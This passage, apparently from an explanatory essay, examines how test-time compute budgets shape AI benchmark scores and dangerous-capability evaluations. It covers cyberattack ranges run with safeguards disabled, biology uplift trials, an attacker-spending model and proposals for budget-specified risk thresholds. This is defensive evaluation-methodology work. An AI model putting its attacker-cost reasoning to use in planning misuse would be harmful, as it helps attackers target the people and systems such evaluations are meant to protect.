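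Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it used experiments about as efficiently as the best expert. On NanoGPT, the same model fell behind people after $3,300 of spending, so the difference between the two results isn't due to one test using a newer model.

TasteVal and the NanoGPT speedrun had different starting points. Each TasteVal task begins from a weak solution to a new problem, with many easy improvements still available, while NanoGPT's record 78 came after almost two years of work by dozens of people. In Cunningham and Shetty's terms, an agent should do best on a tree that nobody has picked, where the easy improvements remain. None of the TasteVal submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, from models or experts, contained an entirely new idea, so a model didn't need one to match an expert with 40 H100 hours.

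The two tests also count different costs. In the NanoGPT test, the agents' cost included every experiment, and experiments made up most of it, while the human cost covered only labor. TasteVal counted H100 time for both agents and people and ignored the difference in pay. An agent that runs many cheap experiments on 32 chips can look wasteful in the NanoGPT test, and TasteVal doesn't let it work that way.

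TasteVal is more useful to a lab with a fixed supply of chips that is deciding who should choose the next experiment on a fresh problem, while the NanoGPT result is more useful to a lab deciding whether to spend its next $10,000 on an agent or an engineer to improve a program that people have already worked on for years. Converting hours into dollars would not make either test a substitute for the other. TasteVal's multiplier applies only to a budget of 40 H100 hours, and the researchers warn that a different budget could change it.

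## Which budget to report when a model is released

Developers usually announce a new model with one score per benchmark, and readers compare it with the previous model's score. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a June 2026 essay that such comparisons can mislead. In one of his examples, the gain of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.4 appeared only when the two models had equal token budgets.

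Suppose an older model scores 80% with 40,000 tokens per task, and a newer one scores 81% with 10,000. The announced scores differ by only one point. But if the older model scores just 65% with 10,000 tokens, the gain at that budget is 16 points.

Brown's other example was Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Google's model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google released it without a separate risk evaluation. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly chosen not to rerun its safety tests on the version of GPT-5 that used parallel computation, because it considered the ordinary version's results "strong proxies". That is reasonable if the extra computation adds little, but a developer can't know this without repeating at least some of the tests at the higher setting.

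In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown made the same case for plotting performance against compute. He thinks the problem is growing because models are working for longer. According to slides for his 2026 Stanford lecture, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and its mathematics olympiad model for hours, while current scaffolds can run for days or weeks. A week is about 60,000 times as long as ten seconds, so two scores for the same model could come from very different amounts of work.

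Brown wants developers to publish score-versus-budget curves and to state the budget behind any score. He also wants the risk thresholds in safety frameworks to include a budget. Without one, there may be no definite answer to whether a model meets a threshold such as "can break into a well-defended network". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of AISI's Zero Energy test at the budget AISI allowed, but it would probably have failed with 10 million tokens.

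### What a curve costs

McFadyen and colleagues' method lets a tester draw a curve from only the longest runs, but those can still be expensive. In the coding benchmark MirrorCode, one model used up to a billion tokens. At the price of AISI's Claude Opus 4.6 runs, about $85 per 100 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost about $850. Five such runs on each of 100 tasks would cost up to $425,000. Most academic groups couldn't afford that, though a large developer could for a major release.

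A tester can save money by using the largest budget on only some of the tasks. These should be a random sample, or the hardest tasks with their results reported separately. If the tester extends only the runs that look promising, the curve will represent those runs and not the whole benchmark.

### No agreed axis

Developers already publish some budget information, but in different units. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The times come from simulations of how long the model takes to respond. For its next release, OpenAI switched to tokens and promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Using fewer output tokens may have little effect on the total in a long agent run.

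A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model matched or exceeded Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task.

Anthropic has also reported scores by effort setting. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarised the card for Fable 5, the model scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 5% to 6% at every setting. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% at its extra-high setting, which is above Fable 5's score at low effort but far below its score at maximum effort.

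A model doesn't always perform best at maximum effort. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected a statement about Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business. The card now gives high effort rather than maximum as the setting for the model's best result. Reporting only the maximum-effort result would have understated what the model could do.

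Minutes, output tokens, dollars and effort settings can't be converted into one another without more information. Token counts also differ between developers' tokenizers, as the Opus 4.7 case showed. Dollars are easier to compare, but prices change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) set prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens on 9 November. The previous versions cost $10 and $50, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A $100 cap therefore bought 25% more tokens than it had the day before.

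Anthropic also sells a fast mode, which generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Fast mode would halve the number of tokens the model could use under a dollar cap, but could more than double it under a time cap.

A developer that publishes tokens by type, elapsed time and cost for the same runs lets readers draw whichever curve they need.

### Whose purse to assume

The point on the curve that should decide whether a model is dangerous depends on how much the people who might misuse the model would spend, which even a perfect curve doesn't show.

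METR describes one way to make this choice explicit. A tester assigns a value to success, subtracts the cost of the run, and finds the spending at which the difference is largest. Suppose the chance of success rises by *b* for every tenfold increase in spending, and a success is worth *V* dollars to an attacker. On a curve of this shape, the most profitable amount to spend is

*x* = *bV* / ln 10, or about 0.43*bV*.

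If *b* is 0.15, an attacker who expects to gain $1,000 from a success should spend about $65, and one who expects to gain $1 million should spend about $65,000. The second attacker's chance of success would be 45 percentage points higher, provided the curve kept rising at the same rate. A test with a $65 cap might measure the risk from petty criminals fairly well but greatly understate the risk from a government.

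For some tasks, the choice of budget hardly matters. Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Almost any attacker could afford that. The choice matters more when a success costs thousands of dollars.

A threshold in dollars also has to allow for falling prices while the model remains in use. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks fell at a median rate of 73-fold a year. The estimate is fragile, since a different way of averaging gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold after excluding one score level distorted by an early, expensive reasoning model. Even at 27-fold, a result that costs $2,700 could cost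 $100 a year later. Some of that saving comes from newer models, though, so it doesn't all apply to the model under test.

### A fixed budget that the model knows

As an alternative to a curve, Brown proposes testing the model with a fixed budget and telling it the budget. This produces a single number that is easy to compare, and it lets the model plan. Liu, Wang and colleagues did something similar by showing search agents their remaining budget, and found that it helped.

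A model told it has 100 million tokens might spend the first 10 million reading and planning, so its progress at that point doesn't show how it would do with a limit of 10 million. To plot performance against budget, the tester has to make a separate run at each level. The shorter runs add few tokens if the levels are far apart. One run each at 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens uses at most 111 million in total, 11% more than the limit for the longest run.

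A fixed budget can apply to each task or to the whole benchmark. Suppose a tester allows 10 million tokens for each of 100 tasks, or a billion in total, and 60 of the tasks take only a million each. Under a per-task cap, the model still has only 10 million tokens for each of the other 40 tasks. Under a shared budget, it has an average of 23.5 million for each. METR notes that these are different ways of using a model and can produce different curves, so a tester needs to say which kind of budget the model had.

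Any fixed budget goes out of date, as AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens has. A benchmark could keep an old cap for continuity and add a larger one every year.

### System cards from 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared how seven AI companies described their safety tests. For hacking challenges, Anthropic reported pass@30 and OpenAI reported pass@12. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 46% in 12 attempts and 79% in 30, so the same model would have looked much more dangerous under Anthropic's measure.

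The companies also used different measures for different subjects. Anthropic reported pass@5 for a long virology test. OpenAI often reported pass@1 for tests of self-improvement, but used a majority vote of 32 answers for multiple-choice questions on biological risks. A majority vote can score lower than a single attempt, so the larger number of answers doesn't mean that OpenAI tested biology harder than hacking.

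These two companies stated their numbers, but the institute found no mention of tools or parallel attempts in Google DeepMind's or Meta's documents, and no reported tests of this kind from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

The November 2026 cards for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra show how budgets affect decisions about risk. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's card on a biology exercise in which people worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of the model with fewer safeguards. In one scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

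A budget in human hours suits a test of how much a model helps people, but it doesn't determine how much computation is used. In 16 hours, one team might ask the model a few questions while another keeps several agents running the whole time.

Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological risk. No report in the exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. A usable threshold needs both a budget and a score, so naming a budget alone would not solve that problem.

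OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November, with separate sections for the tests behind its High and Critical thresholds in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's conclusions that Astra and Sol both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that Astra also met the High threshold for AI self-improvement but Sol, the cheaper model, did not. OpenAI states these conclusions as facts about the models, without mentioning the test budget.

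The missing budget matters less for the thresholds that Astra crossed. If a model shows a dangerous ability at any realistic budget, a larger budget won't take it away. The budget matters more for Sol's result on self-improvement, because a model that falls short of a threshold at one budget might reach it at a larger one. Developers should therefore give the most detail about budgets when they conclude that a model is below a threshold.

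### What rules and frameworks ask for

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements for general-purpose models on those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That figure excludes computation used after training. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi) gives as a counterexample DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after training with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the threshold.

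In an essay, Ruiloba Portilla estimated how far inference can replace training. To score 70% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The essay describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 14-fold is closer to 1.2.

He concludes that training thresholds are still useful, because models trained with more computation scored higher at every token budget. But they don't establish what a model below the threshold can do.

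Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks them to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic misusers could, and mentions adapting test-time compute as one way to do this. It also asks them to give their testers enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs. It doesn't set a number of tokens or attempts, so two companies could follow it with very different budgets.

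Company frameworks have used similar language. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for tests at the highest capability tier of a model's settings. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for tests with enough resources to extrapolate to what realistic attackers could do. Anthropic's wording is closer to what Brown wants because it ties the testing budget to an attacker, but it doesn't specify the size of the attacker's budget.

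Caparelli Piochi proposes adding technical annexes to the EU Code. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call to the model, and would test for dangerous abilities at that maximum. Auditors could check the declaration against signed technical specifications and logs.

The proposal's per-call limit doesn't cap the total used on a task, because an agent can make hundreds of calls, as Caparelli Piochi also notes. With a limit of 100,000 reasoning tokens per call, 500 calls could use 50 million. A declaration would need to cover the whole task, but the provider may not control the total if the customer supplies the scaffold. For models with public weights, the developer can't enforce any limit, so Caparelli Piochi would require only a disclosure.

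A threshold that specifies its budget might read: "The model completes the attack in at least one of ten attempts, each with 100 million total tokens and no feedback on correctness." Two laboratories could test a model against this threshold and expect similar results. The figures would need regular revision as attackers' resources and prices changed.

### Whether cheap runs predict expensive ones

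If testers could predict the result of a billion-token run from 10-million-token runs, much of the cost objection would disappear. Ruiloba Portilla's data are somewhat encouraging, because scores flattened at high token counts for models from every period he examined. But the budget at which scores peaked generally grew over time, so testers can't reliably use last year's models to predict where this year's will level off.

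The flattening also doesn't describe any single model, because each point on his curves averages the ten best models in a range of token use, and neighbouring points may average different models. Many of the benchmarks consist of short questions, which may need fewer tokens than a long cyberattack or software project.

Slopes don't transfer well between benchmarks either. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench.

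Even on a single benchmark, measurements at small budgets can fit very different futures. Here are two invented curves for the same model. One is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and the other is an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 60%:

| Tokens allowed | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 300,000 | 20.5% | 19.5% |
| 1 million | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 million | 38.6% | 39.7% |
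| 10 million | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| 100 million | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| 1 billion | 84.4% | 59.1% |

The line and the S-shaped curve never differ by much more than a point up to 10 million tokens, but they differ by 25 points at a billion. The slope at 10 million tokens is only weak evidence for which one is right. Between 5 and 10 million, the line gains 5.5 points and the S-shaped curve gains 4.5. With 500 independent runs, the standard error of that gain is about one point, as large as the difference between the two.

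One more measurement, at 100 million tokens, would help much more than a better fit to the cheap data. The two predictions are almost ten points apart there, so 200 independent runs would usually be enough to tell which is closer. At $85 a run, that would cost at most $17,000, a tenth of the price of the same number of billion-token runs.

Predictions are more reliable when the extra budget goes into repeated attempts, because a formula gives the effect of adding independent attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues explained why coverage follows a power law and used that explanation to make forecasts. They estimated how the chance of success varies between tasks and calculated the coverage curve from that estimate. Their forecasts of the power law's exponent were as accurate as those from a direct fit that used roughly a hundred to ten thousand times as much computation.

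Tasks that the model hasn't solved yet make forecasting difficult. Suppose it fails 40 tasks on all 100 attempts at each, for a total of 4,000 failures. It may have no chance on any of them. But if it had a 0.05% chance on every attempt, it would still fail all 4,000 about 14% of the time, and it would solve about 99% of those tasks within 10,000 attempts each. The same data are compatible with solving none of the 40 and with solving nearly all of them, so a forecast depends on an assumption about how many tasks are nearly impossible and how many are completely impossible.

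OpenAI has published a curve showing how the probability that one of its models would solve a hard math problem varied with test-time compute, as METR notes. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured a limit on how fast that number can grow with *n*. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved the conjecture.

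Such a curve avoids averaging over easy and hard tasks. It also shows whether the model would be likely to find the answer again, and on what budget, which the announcement of a solution can't show. But OpenAI drew the curve for a problem that its model had solved. For a problem that no run has solved, the measured curve is zero at every budget, so it can't be extrapolated to larger budgets.

The value of a higher probability of success depends on the use. For an open problem in mathematics, one verified success is enough, so going from 1% to 10% could cut the expected number of attempts from 100 to 10. For routine work, METR suggests counting "nines" of reliability with −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. Going from 90% to 99% adds one nine, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%, although the second increase would be hard to see on an ordinary plot.

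### A budget line

A developer can put most of what a reader needs into a few lines beside the score. Here is an invented example for a benchmark of 100 agent tasks:

> The model scored **42.0%**, averaged over five attempts per task. Each attempt was capped at 50 million total tokens, including cached input, and the model was not told the cap. Attempts used a mean of 20 million tokens, and 38% of failed runs reached the cap. The model made one submission per attempt, with no selection and no feedback on correctness. The mean cost per attempt was $30 at list prices of 9 November 2026. At the cap, the score was rising by 8.6 points per tenfold increase in tokens (95% interval 5 to 15).

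The slope uses McFadyen and colleagues' measure. Of the 500 runs, 13 first succeeded between 25 and 50 million tokens, so the last doubling in tokens raised the success rate by 2.6 percentage points, equivalent to 8.6 points per tenfold increase. The interval treats the runs as independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Since the slope is clearly above zero, a reader should take 42% as a lower bound.

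However, more tokens per attempt could help the 38% of failed runs that reached the token cap, but probably not the other 62%, which stopped before reaching it. Those runs might need a fresh attempt or a better scaffold.

The cost is based on an average run with 19 million cached tokens, 800,000 tokens of new input and 200,000 of output. That run costs $29.60 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, with a 90% discount for cached tokens and no fee for storing them. It would have cost $37 at the previous version's prices. Readers can update the figure if they have the token counts and the date.

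If the tester had told the model its token cap, the slope would have been harder to measure. The model might have paced itself to finish by 50 million tokens, so the tester would have needed separate runs with a cap of 25 million. With 500 independent runs at each cap and scores of 39.4% and 42.0%, the interval for the slope would run from about −12 to 29 points per tenfold increase in the cap. Comparing results task by task would narrow the interval, but a tester may have to choose between letting the model plan around its cap and measuring the slope precisely.

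The line should also name the scaffold and any unusual access, such as the disabled safeguards in AISI's Zero Energy tests.
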